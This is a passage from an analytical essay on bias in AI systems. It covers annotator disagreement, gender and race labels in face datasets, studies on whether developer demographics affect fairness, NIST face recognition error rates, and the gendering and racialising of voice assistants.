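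The minority may also be right, and treating disagreement as error doesn't show who made the error. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos note that sometimes only the people targeted by coded language will recognise it. If the firm wants to know whether a phrase is a slur against Bs, the two Bs may recognise it as one while the six As see nothing wrong.

Maurer and colleagues cite a study in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Writing in a dialect is not an insult, so the second tendency looks like a mistake. If a firm hired enough annotators who shared it, the mistake would become the majority view, and the firm would then count a filter as wrong for not making it.

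Whether there is a right answer about offensiveness depends on what a firm asks its annotators. Anyone can check whether a comment contains a word from a given list. Whether most members of a particular group would be offended is also a factual question, but the sensible way to answer it is to ask them. If the firm asks only "Is this offensive?", some annotators will report their own reaction and others will guess how strangers would react. Some of their disagreement will then come from the vague question, which the firm can rewrite. If annotators still disagree when clearly asked about their own reactions, their disagreement is not an error that a vote could correct.

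### Categories for gender and race

Annotators can choose only among the labels someone offers them, and for gender there are usually two. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition, software that infers a person's gender from photographs or video. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the 58 papers reviewed treated gender as having two values, and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

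Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial face-analysis services in *How Computers See Gender*. According to CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), the services got transgender people's gender wrong more than a third of the time and never classified a non-binary person correctly. They would have misclassified non-binary people even with more photographs of them in the training data, because a classifier that can answer only "man" or "woman" is wrong about everyone who is neither.

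The errors about transgender people raise a different problem. A customer who buys a "gender classifier" will reasonably expect it to report people's gender, even though the company could reply that it predicts how a stranger would read a face and that the stranger would have made the same mistake. An annotator looking at a photograph can supply only an impression, so a firm that wants to know someone's gender has to ask that person.

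Mistakes can be as trivial as a badly aimed advertisement or as dangerous as a medical misdiagnosis. *Queering the Ethics of AI* (Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri, 2024) gives both examples and also describes airport body scanners with settings for men and women only. When such a scanner flags a transgender traveller, an officer without suitable training may step in and make matters worse. Human review is a common safeguard against software errors, but here the reviewer may share the assumption built into the software.

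*Much Ado About Gender* (2023) presents the two-gender scheme as a product of European colonisation that erased other genders in Indigenous and non-Western societies. This is an instance of Wynter's argument that Europeans mistook their own idea of the human for a universal one. The paper's claim is too strong if it means that only Europeans distinguished men from women. Critics of gender classifiers need only the weaker claim that some societies have recognised other genders too, because that makes two labels inadequate for a product sold worldwide.

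Race labels also often come from observers, including those in the FairFace and GCC-FER datasets. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, object that guessing race or gender from a picture can entrench stereotypes, hurt the people pictured and make later research less valid. But an observer's guess has at least one good use. An auditor who suspects that security guards stop people who look Black needs to know how those people look to guards, which may differ from how they describe themselves. A medical researcher studying inherited disease needs information about ancestry, for which an observer's guess is a poor substitute.

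ImageNet's person categories had a more basic fault because its makers took them from WordNet, a database of English words that includes insults and moral judgements as well as jobs and hobbies. In *Large Image Datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu criticised ImageNet and a similar collection, Tiny Images, for using photographs of people without their consent and inheriting offensive labels from WordNet. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 in response to their findings.

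ImageNet's researchers reviewed its 2,832 person categories and judged 1,593 of them unsafe. They considered only 158 of the other 1,239 visual enough to illustrate with photographs. "Philanthropist", for example, is harmless, but a person's face doesn't show whether they give money away. Adding philanthropists from more countries would make the photographs more diverse, but they still wouldn't show what makes someone a philanthropist.

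### Wider collections or fewer predictions

Researchers disagree about what to do when a dataset represents some groups badly. Some want to collect better data from more people, with their consent. Others warn that this can help companies and governments watch those people, and would rather some of these systems were never built.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, is one of the most careful attempts at better data. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) argues for photographs that reflect human diversity and that people provide willingly for fair pay. Xiang and colleagues, who built the collection, report that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin tone. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their pay, which for half of them was at least 12 times the applicable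 minimum wage.

Such detail can reveal why a system fails. Face verification software checks whether two photographs show the same person. The models the researchers tested were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced the gap to the greater variety of those people's hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the software less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

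FHIBE isn't a representative sample of humanity. About 45% of it comes from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4% from Europe. Half of its combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone have nine photographs or fewer, so an apparent gap between two of these groups could easily be due to chance. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, add that older people are under-represented and that participants had to pass an English test. Recruiters also excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including Illinois and Texas, presumably because of laws on personal data. If so, laws that protect people's privacy also kept them out of a test of fairness. Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri describe the same trade-off in Europe.

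Collecting photographs with consent is also expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each, and then rejected almost two-thirds of them. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. At $10.75 each, 1.2 million photographs, the size of the ImageNet collection described earlier, would cost nearly $13 million before any checking. FHIBE's terms forbid developers to train models on it, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. A developer can use it to find out that a product fails older people, but will usually need other photographs to fix the problem.

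One argument against making datasets more inclusive is that a system may be used against the people added. Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri mention an allegation that the Chinese government tested software on Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to profile them better. If this is true, Uighurs would have had little reason to welcome a more representative dataset. Xiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that collecting more data from a marginalised group can add to its "hypervisibility".

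Poor accuracy does not reliably protect people from surveillance. A facial recognition camera that cannot tell members of a minority apart may fail to recognise a protester, but it may also match an innocent person to a wanted one. Better data would make false matches less likely and protesters easier to recognise. People who object to being tracked at all have good reason to oppose the camera, whatever its error rate.

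Whether it is good for a system to work perfectly for everyone depends on what it is used for. A car that detects every pedestrian is plainly better than one that misses some, and people who have dark skin or use wheelchairs have a strong interest in appearing in its training and test data. But software that picks out members of an ethnic minority in a crowd would be worse if it worked perfectly. It is not even clear what a perfect gender classifier would do, since some people's faces do not reveal how they identify. *Much Ado About Gender* notes that transgender and gender non-conforming people report harm from software assigning them a gender without their agreement. Training the software on more photographs would not address that objection.

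Someone who refuses to predict a category such as race can still record it. Nobody could have discovered that emotion classifiers put negative labels on smiling Black faces without a record of race. An auditor can ask volunteers for their ancestry and use the answers only to compare error rates, whereas a shop that guesses its customers' race gives them no say in how they are classified.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. But as Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri explain, it lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The ban does not list gender, so it does not cover software that sorts faces into men and women.

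## Do developers' own demographics shape what they build?

Annotators supply the labels, but developers decide what to build, which data to use and when a system is good enough to release. Most developers are men. In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that women made up 26% of the people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other jobs. Women were 18% of new "members of technical staff", as AI laboratories often call the people who design and build their models. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), men and women were hired into data annotation jobs about equally, but annotation jobs had a median pay of $51,000, compared with $223,000 for technical staff.

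LinkedIn analysed roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles at other companies, but only 13% of executive positions in the AI industry (Carrier Management, 2026).

LinkedIn's release covers gender and education but not race, and figures on race are much harder to find. A 2019 sample of about 400 machine learning engineers and students in the United States was 71% male. It was 52% East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes the sample as slightly more diverse than American software engineers as a whole. Most of its members came from a single university course, so it can't establish the makeup of the whole field. Still, it suggests that the usual complaint about "white men" is only half right, at least in the United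 States, because the sample was mostly male but not mostly white.

### Four routes from builder to system

A developer's background could affect a system through personal prejudice. An engineer who believes that women are bad at maths might see a program give women low scores and not suspect a fault. If this happens often, we would expect code written by women to be less biased against women.

If everyone on a team learned the same methods and had similar experiences, they may all overlook the same fault. Such *correlated errors*, or mistakes that people tend to make on the same cases, can cause trouble even if nobody is prejudiced. A mixed team could then do better than a uniform one even if its members are no better individually.

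Developers also choose what to build and test. If nobody at a phone maker wears a face veil, its developers may never think to test a smile-triggered camera on someone who does. An auditor who read the camera's code might find nothing wrong with it.

Finally, developers tend to use whatever data is easiest to get. An engineer in Stockholm will probably start with photographs of Swedes. This has more to do with where she works than with who she is, since a Nigerian colleague at the next desk would find the same photographs.

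In the opinion column *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, Werder, Cao and colleagues argue that developers with similar demographic backgrounds make similar misjudgements, and that a team should reflect the people its system affects. For example, they say a team with little variety in skin colour may overlook how facial recognition works on different skin tones. That could happen because the members share a blind spot, because they never test the software on darker skin, or because they have few photographs of it. These explanations call for different remedies, but people often conflate them. The column's writers also argue that technical fixes to data and algorithms cannot deal effectively with biases that come from developers, but they do not test this experimentally.

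### An experiment on 400 engineers

Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment in which engineers each wrote a program to predict how well people would do on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The researchers ran every program on the same 20,000 people, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills that includes test results, so the right answers did not depend on annotators' opinions.

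About four-fifths of the participants were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. They had worked for 1.2 years on average, and 31% had already been software engineers at a household-name company. The others were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four groups:

| Group | Training data | Help with bias |
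|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered their plan in advance. The plan describes the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience", biased against women because it contained people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at maths. They scored every program on a representative sample, because firms often train a system on whatever data they have and then release it to everyone. Within each group they also varied the incentives, such as how accurate a student's program had to be to pass and how much extra credit students earned for greater accuracy.

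Cowgill and colleagues looked for bias in two ways. They compared the predictions with people's real scores, which would show whether a program underestimated women. They also fed the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. If a program predicts 270 points for the man in a pair and 262 for the woman, only gender can explain the difference.

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data produced less biased programs, and about a third of that benefit came from extra effort. These engineers spent more hours on the task and responded more to the incentives, perhaps because an hour's work achieved more with good data.

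The reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but did little to reduce bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, or that engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did. However, errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men. Two men's programs were more likely than a man's and a woman's to make errors about the same people, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

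VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its article after misinterpreting the findings, according to a note at the top, but the web address still contains the words "white men are the worst". The corrected article states that individuals were more or less equally biased. Men can make the same mistakes as one another without making more or worse mistakes than women.

The finding of no difference is more convincing for gender than for race. The sample of 400 included about 116 women (29%), or 29 in each group, but only about 20 Black or Latino engineers (5%), or five in each group. With only five people per group, the study could detect only a very large difference by race.

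The experiment also leaves out much of what developers do. The researchers chose the task, supplied the data and designed the test, so they could study prejudice in the code and correlated errors, but not the choices developers make before they write code. If an all-male team at a company buys a dataset with few women in it, for example, the resulting bias comes from both the data and the team. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, summarised a talk by Cowgill as showing that biased data and biased programmers both affected the outcome, because data, effort and incentives work together. But an engineer may put less work into a poor dataset without being prejudiced.

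### What averaging can remove

Suppose two engineers each build a program to predict test scores. The errors of each program have variance *v*, which measures how widely they scatter, and the correlation between the two sets of errors is *r*. If the firm averages the two predictions, the variance of the error is

¼(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) = *v*(1 + *r*)/2.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *v* is 100. If the programs' errors are strongly correlated, with *r* = 0.8, averaging reduces the variance only to 90. If *r* = 0.2, it falls to 60. Cowgill and colleagues found this kind of gain when they averaged across genders.

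Adding engineers reduces the variance less than one might expect. With *n* engineers, it is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which never falls below *rv*.

| Correlation | One engineer | Two | Ten | Thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 82 | About 80 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 60 | 28 | About 20 |

Two engineers who make different mistakes therefore do better than thousands who make mostly the same ones.

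As with annotators' ratings, averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose both programs underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, as they might if both engineers trained them on the same skewed data. The average of their predictions also underestimates women's scores by 10 points. It is still more accurate than either program alone, because averaging reduces the variance. The mean squared error for women, which is 10² plus the variance, falls from 200 to 160 when *r* = 0.2.

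Mixed teams can reduce bias by averaging their programs' predictions if their members' biases differ. For example, if one program underestimates women by 10 points and another by 2, the average underestimates them by 6. But Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that men's and women's programs differed in this bias, so their result supports mixed teams more as a way to improve accuracy than as a way to treat women fairly.

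The same reasoning applies when colleagues check each other's work. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, the chance that both miss the same fault is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The chance is about 17% when *r* = 0.8 and 7% when *r* = 0.2. This is probably the best argument for expecting a mixed team to notice more problems, though it assumes that the reviewers' oversights differ.

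It also assumes that both reviewers have a say. Cowgill's engineers worked alone, and the researchers later combined their programs' predictions, giving each program a fixed weight. Real teams argue, defer to the boss and run out of time. If four men regularly overrule the one woman on their team, the product will gain little from her making different mistakes. Werder and colleagues similarly warn against "diversity washing", shallow gestures that change nothing important.

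### Face recognition and the place of development

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than other faces, which psychologists call the *other-race effect*. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2009), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, found a similar effect in software. They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that most security uses require, the Western algorithm recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian algorithm did the reverse.

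The software learns from photographs, not from its engineers' own difficulty with unfamiliar faces. In a second test, which covered all settings, both the Western and the East Asian algorithms did better on white faces, which were the majority in the database. The advantage was much larger for the Western algorithm, so where an algorithm came from still made a difference.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tested face recognition on a much larger scale. A *false positive*, a match between two different people, could unlock a phone for a stranger or send the police to the wrong house. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant,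 for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

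Some algorithms developed in China partly reversed this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than for white ones. Grother and colleagues suggest that a developer's location stands in for the races of the people in its training photographs. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not train any algorithms or analyse the causes of the differences.

The difficulty is that a company's location affects its staff and its data at the same time. A company in Beijing is likely to have mostly Chinese engineers, Chinese photographs and Chinese customers. One in Berlin is likely to have mostly German ones. Suppose that either the photographs or the engineers' own backgrounds decide which faces the software recognises best:

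| Engineers | Training photographs | Best on, if photographs decide | Best on, if engineers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | Chinese faces | Chinese faces |
| German | German | German faces | German faces |
| Chinese | German | German faces | Chinese faces |
| German | Chinese | Chinese faces | German faces |

Both explanations predict the same results for the ordinary companies in the first two rows, the kind that Phillips and NIST mostly had available to compare. Their predictions differ only in the last two rows. A researcher could test those predictions by randomly giving teams different photographs, much as Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers different data.

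Some indirect evidence suggests that data matters more than developers' demographics. Cowgill's American sample included many engineers of East Asian descent. If it is typical, an absence of such engineers probably doesn't explain why American companies' software has trouble with East Asian faces. The companies may instead have too few photographs of East Asian people. However, the people who build face recognition software may differ from Cowgill's sample, and an engineer's background could still influence which photographs a company buys.

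The gap between men and women is even harder to attribute to the developers' demographics. Grother and colleagues found that false positives were two to five times as common among women as among men with most algorithms and sets of photographs. Mostly male teams might be the cause, but so might anything else the algorithms have in common, and the researchers had no software from mostly female teams to compare.

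Large differences between groups persist in NIST's more recent results. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches that compare one photograph with a whole database. Its examples include false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Other software it cites had rates no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

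NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database, since a search is more likely to go wrong when there are more similar people to confuse. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, a ratio of 3.4. If false matches occur within the same group and rise in proportion to its size, group size accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the software itself for the remaining factor of about 60. The same rough correction raises the figure for West African women, because the database contains only 10,675 of them. Their 19 times as many false matches implies that the software confuses any two of them about 50 times as often as any two Eastern European women.

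Another set of NIST's tests compares pairs of photographs matched for sex, age group and region of birth, so the make-up of a database cannot distort the error rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers those tests, lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false positives. These unequal false positives can occur even with excellent photographs, whereas false negatives depend heavily on lighting and camera angle. Poor lighting in photographs of dark-skinned travellers is therefore a different problem from their under-representation in training data.

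Developers can do a great deal about these gaps. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the false positive rates of some companies' database searches, and one of those companies, Idemia, had publicly described how it achieved this. They observed that companies entering NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to publish results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates as well. If that works, a testing agency can change developers' priorities without changing their demographics.

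### Studies of diverse teams

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked developers directly. They drew on interviews with 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. Sixteen were men, and 20 were white. The researchers grouped the answers into six benefits of diversity, including spotting bias, encouraging empathy and making decisions more inclusive.

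The most persuasive examples concern what developers choose to build and test. One participant described how a deaf colleague made the team rethink its design, so that accessibility was no longer an afterthought. Others said that mixed teams had noticed defaults based on men's experience. An experiment like Cowgill's would not have revealed this, because the task was already fixed.

Still, the researchers did not measure whether the resulting systems were fairer. They asked people at one company about the role of diversity, so the participants were likely to think of occasions when it helped. (The paper also reports less than five hours of recordings, too little for so many interviews of at least 23 minutes each.) The deaf colleague knew something the others did not, but the team might have learned much of it by paying deaf people to test the product.

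In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues gave 27 pairs of software students a list of possible features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it (for example, by flagging applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny) and eight were neutral. Each pair rated every feature from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

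After the task, the students privately reported their gender, race, sexual orientation and other characteristics. The researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because this gave them two groups of similar size. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in 14 neither did. The averages per pair were:

| Decision | At least one LGBTQIA+ student | Neither |
|---|---|---|
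| Gave a fair feature top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair feature | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of these fair decisions, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Rejected a fair feature or gave an unfair one top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

On average, the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student rejected nearly one more unfair feature than the other pairs, but they were less likely to give fair features top priority. Their overall lead was less than half a decision out of 16. The difference in mistakes per pair was even smaller. The 13 pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student made 28 mistakes and the other 14 pairs made 32, so one more mistake in the first group and one fewer in the second would give the first group the higher rate.

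Magalhães and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance because the sample was too small, and they caution against generalising from students to professionals. The paper's title suggests a much stronger conclusion. Although the students were paired at random, their sexual orientation could not be randomly assigned, so the two groups may also have differed in gender, politics or other traits associated with sexual orientation.

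The comparison also doesn't quite test the effect of diversity, because two gay students would count as a diverse pair even though they share the characteristic that defines the groups. If the pairs' decisions really did differ, the reason could be that individual LGBTQIA+ students were more alert to discrimination, rather than that the two members of a pair brought different views.

Park (2025) surveyed AI professionals in Silicon Valley and distinguished value diversity (differences in beliefs, goals and principles) from demographic diversity (differences in characteristics such as gender and race). In preliminary results, respondents reported less AI bias where value diversity was greater, but demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to bias or to efforts to reduce it.

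This fits the finding that annotators' gender or race poorly predicted their individual views. A firm could hire men and women of several races who all went to the same university and want the same things from the product. But Park's respondents were describing their own industry and were surveyed only once. People who consider their colleagues open-minded may also think better of their products. Teams that already care about bias may seek out people with different values, in which case the concern for bias came before the diversity of values.

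No study here shows that changing a team's demographics makes its finished system treat people more fairly. Cowgill and colleagues come closest, because they randomised the conditions and measured the output, and they found that the data mattered more than demographics. The interviews give good reason to think that a team can miss things its members have never experienced, but they do not show how often this happens or whether hiring is the best way to prevent it.

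### Fair hiring and fair software

People may want more women or Black engineers in AI for the engineers' sake or for the users'. The argument for the engineers' sake is about justice. The typical AI job advertised in the United States offers about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs, and people in these jobs make decisions that affect millions of others. If unfair barriers keep women out, those women lose money and influence, whether or not they would have built anything different.

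Women's 26% share of hires does not by itself prove that such barriers exist, because it does not show how many women applied or wanted to. Someone who argues from justice needs evidence about schools, hiring and working conditions, not about bias in software. VentureBeat, for example, mentions a survey in which American girls were less confident than boys that they could learn computer science. This may be a sign that adults discourage girls, but the survey cannot establish that.

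The argument that diversity reduces bias does depend on that evidence, so relying on it alone is risky. If a company hired women solely to make its products fairer, Cowgill's finding about their code would be a reason to stop. Nobody asks men to show that hiring them reduces bias. The argument can also create extra work for women and minority engineers, whose colleagues may expect them to find every problem that affects people like them.

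A third argument is that people should have a say in systems that affect them, which is close to Gebru's view about who takes part in decisions. Hiring can only partly achieve this. An engineer does not represent other people of her race or gender as an elected politician represents voters, and she may have little in common with them. According to LinkedIn, 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, so even a workforce that matched the population by race and gender would differ from it in education and probably in income.

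Small teams also cannot follow Werder and colleagues' recommendation to mirror all their users. If a group makes up 5% of a product's user population and a company picks ten developers at random from that population, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even with perfectly fair hiring, the company would need to pay people from that group to try the product and report problems.

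## Giving machines a gender and a race

Developers choose a machine's data and tests, and also how it presents itself. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, reports in *The Rise of Gendered AI and Its Troubling Repercussions* (2019) that a designer of Google's voice assistant told *The Atlantic* his team had imagined it as a young woman from Colorado. The character was supposed to have a history degree, to have won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and to enjoy kayaking. When users asked the assistant whether it was a woman, it replied, "I'm all-inclusive".

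### What people go by

People assign a gender to a machine based on cues as small as the pitch of its voice or the length of its hair. *How Can I Help You?* describes an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people associated a high-pitched synthetic voice with a "female" computer and a low-pitched one with a "male" computer. In a later study, people described short-haired robots as more assertive and long-haired ones as more caring. They also thought a "male" robot was better suited to repairing equipment.

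A name and a place of origin can have a similar effect. In the HRI Podcast episode *Robots And Racism* (2019), the psychologist Friederike Eyssel described showing Germans pictures of a supposedly new robot. Some learned that it had a typically Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. According to Eyssel, they judged it much as people tend to judge members of groups other than their own.

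Users can see a race in software that has no body. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, cite research on therapy chatbots that used Jake, Darnell and Antonio as white, Black and Hispanic names and found that people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race. Dialect can also suggest a race. Cave and Dihal cite Mark Marino's argument that ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, wrote standard white middle-class English, which many users presumably did not recognize as a dialect.

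The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robotics has a race problem* (2019), suggests that people may also see a robot as belonging to a particular race if workers of that race do most of the same job.

Designers cannot stop people from giving a machine a gender or a race by declaring it neutral. Apple's Siri told users it was "genderless like cacti and certain species of fish", yet people who shared drawings of voice assistants online nearly always drew young, attractive women. Sparrow makes a similar point about race. He regards race as a social relation, so in his view a robot has a race if most people respond to it as though it did, even if its designers never considered race. He grants that a robot has no experience of racism. Even someone who finds it odd to say that a robot has a race can accept the testable part of his claim, that people treat robots differently according to the race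 they see in them.

### UNESCO's case against female assistants

UNESCO argues that companies make their AI assistants female by default, give them a servile role, and let users abuse them unchallenged, and that users then treat women the same way.

There was good evidence for the first premise in 2019. Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana had only female voices, and Google's assistant and Siri had female voices by default in most markets. Of 70 voice assistants that researchers examined, more than two-thirds had only female voices. Siri did, however, use a male voice by default in British English, French, Dutch and Arabic. In 2021, Apple began asking new English-speaking users to choose a voice. But the Gender Equity Policy Institute's 2026 report still describes women's names and voices as typical of both assistants and AI companions.

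The servile role comes partly from the product, because any assistant takes orders, but companies decide whether to present the assistant as a woman. UNESCO found that company representatives most often described the assistants as "helpful" and "humble". When a user asked whether Alexa was happy, it answered, "I'm happy when I'm helping you." In Google's advertisement for a service that books restaurant tables, a female voice took the user's instructions and a male voice phoned the restaurant.

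The evidence on how assistants respond to abuse has gone out of date fastest. In 2017 the news site Quartz insulted four assistants and recorded their replies. When a tester called Siri a bitch, it replied, "I'd blush if I could", while Alexa thanked the tester for the feedback. About 17,000 people signed a petition asking companies to change such replies, and by April 2019 Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". UNESCO acknowledged the change but objected that assistants still rarely called abuse inappropriate. These tests are a poor guide to assistants that now run on language models, so researchers would have to repeat them.

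UNESCO's most important premise is that people who order a female-voiced machine about come to treat women the same way, but it has less evidence for this than for its other premises. It quotes Safiya Noble, who regards such commands as "powerful socialization tools", and the psychologist Calvin Lai, who says that people's associations depend on how often they encounter them. It also mentions a parent who blamed Amazon's smart speaker for a child's rudeness, and a writer who refuses to date men who yell at voice assistants. None of them compared people who used female voices with people who used male ones, and men who shout at Alexa may already have been shouting at women before they bought it.

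UNESCO also cites a survey that asked people whether they could name a female leader in technology. Only 8.3% said they could, and half of those gave a name. A quarter of the names were Siri or Alexa, which comes to about 1% of respondents, some of whom may have been joking.

To test the premise, researchers could randomly give households an assistant with a man's or a woman's voice and, some months later, measure how household members treat women. Hitron, Morag and Erel tested a related idea in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*. They had a robot moderate debates between a man and a woman, sometimes in line with gender stereotypes, to see whether the participants' own thinking became more stereotypical. They varied how the robot treated men and women but not the robot's own apparent gender, so their experiment could not settle the question about voices.

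UNESCO expected the problem to grow as assistants became companions. It warned that emotionally expressive female machines could present women as endlessly patient and without needs of their own. That description fits a companion that is always available and never has a bad day, but again, no one has proven that its users come to expect the same of women. People can still object to the portrayal itself, as they object to a demeaning advertisement without proving that it changed anyone's behaviour.

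### Do users prefer women's voices?

Companies reply that they are giving customers what they want. Amazon told *Business Insider* that its research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant. But UNESCO cites studies with mixed findings. Some suggest that most people prefer low-pitched male voices, and others that people prefer the voice of the opposite sex. In others, listeners liked a female voice for help and a male voice for authoritative statements.

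The last finding fits what some companies have done. Japanese brokerage firms used a female voice to read out share prices and a male one to confirm transactions. In Germany in the late 1990s, BMW recalled a car with a female navigation voice because so many drivers complained about taking directions from a "woman".

Companies may be right that customers prefer a woman's voice for taking orders and a man's for giving them, but that preference is the stereotype UNESCO objects to. A company could fairly say that it is not its job to reform its customers. But it can satisfy them by asking each one to choose a voice, so this argument justifies offering a female voice, not making it the default.

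A machine's gender may also matter less than both sides assume. Science Friday reports that the roboticist Ayanna Howard looked at whether a robot's gender affected how people responded to it, and found that people tended to doubt robots' competence whatever human traits the robots had.

Some developers would rather avoid gender altogether. In interviews for *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare*, an engineer said that people can't assign a gender to voices between male and female, but that such voices are technically harder to make. A marketing expert thought a neutral approach was more inclusive.

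Listeners may not agree that a voice between male and female is neutral. Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023), in *Do Robots Have Sex?*, list appearance, tone of voice and speech repertoire among the features that might lead people to gender a robot. If an assistant with an in-between voice is called Sunny and apologises often, many users may still call it "she". A good test would let listeners describe the voice in their own words, since a question that offers "male", "female" and "neutral" prompts them to think about gender. Alibaba avoided an obvious gender by giving its assistant a cartoonish voice, and some of its speakers have screens that resemble a cartoon cat's eyes. This approach may suit a kitchen speaker better than a bank's assistant.

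### The whiteness of AI

Cave and Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as white in colour, race or both. In April 2020 they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in a browser that kept their location and past searches from affecting the results. Many of the top pictures were abstract, but two showed white people's hands and two showed white robots. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced a larger share of white machines.

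In film, white actors played the Terminator, RoboCop and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, and voiced HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Samantha in *Her*. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that recent series such as *Westworld* have more varied casts.

Their discussion of voices relies on two stories from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. A former Apple employee who had worked on Siri's recognition of Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market". In the other story, a Black computer scientist gave his app a white-sounding voice to avoid "friction". The boss and the computer scientist both chose consciously, and neither had to dislike Black people to do so.

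Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. One is that white creators treat whiteness as the normal way to be human, much as critics of "the human" argue, and so reproduce it without noticing. They think this explanation is incomplete because the same film industry has often given aliens non-white features. For example, Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, was an East Asian caricature.

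Their next explanation is that Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people. White audiences therefore imagine machines that might surpass them as superior versions of themselves. Their final explanation is that women of colour do much of the housework that wealthier people avoid, and white robot servants would allow a fantasy of leisure without people of colour.

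The explanation about white creators works better for film-makers and illustrators than for engineers, at least if Cowgill's mostly non-white American sample is typical. If people associate whiteness with intelligence and status, they should choose lighter machines for professional jobs than for manual ones, which researchers can test. The servant explanation is harder to test because a white household robot would fit it, but a designer might also choose white to make the robot look clean or futuristic.

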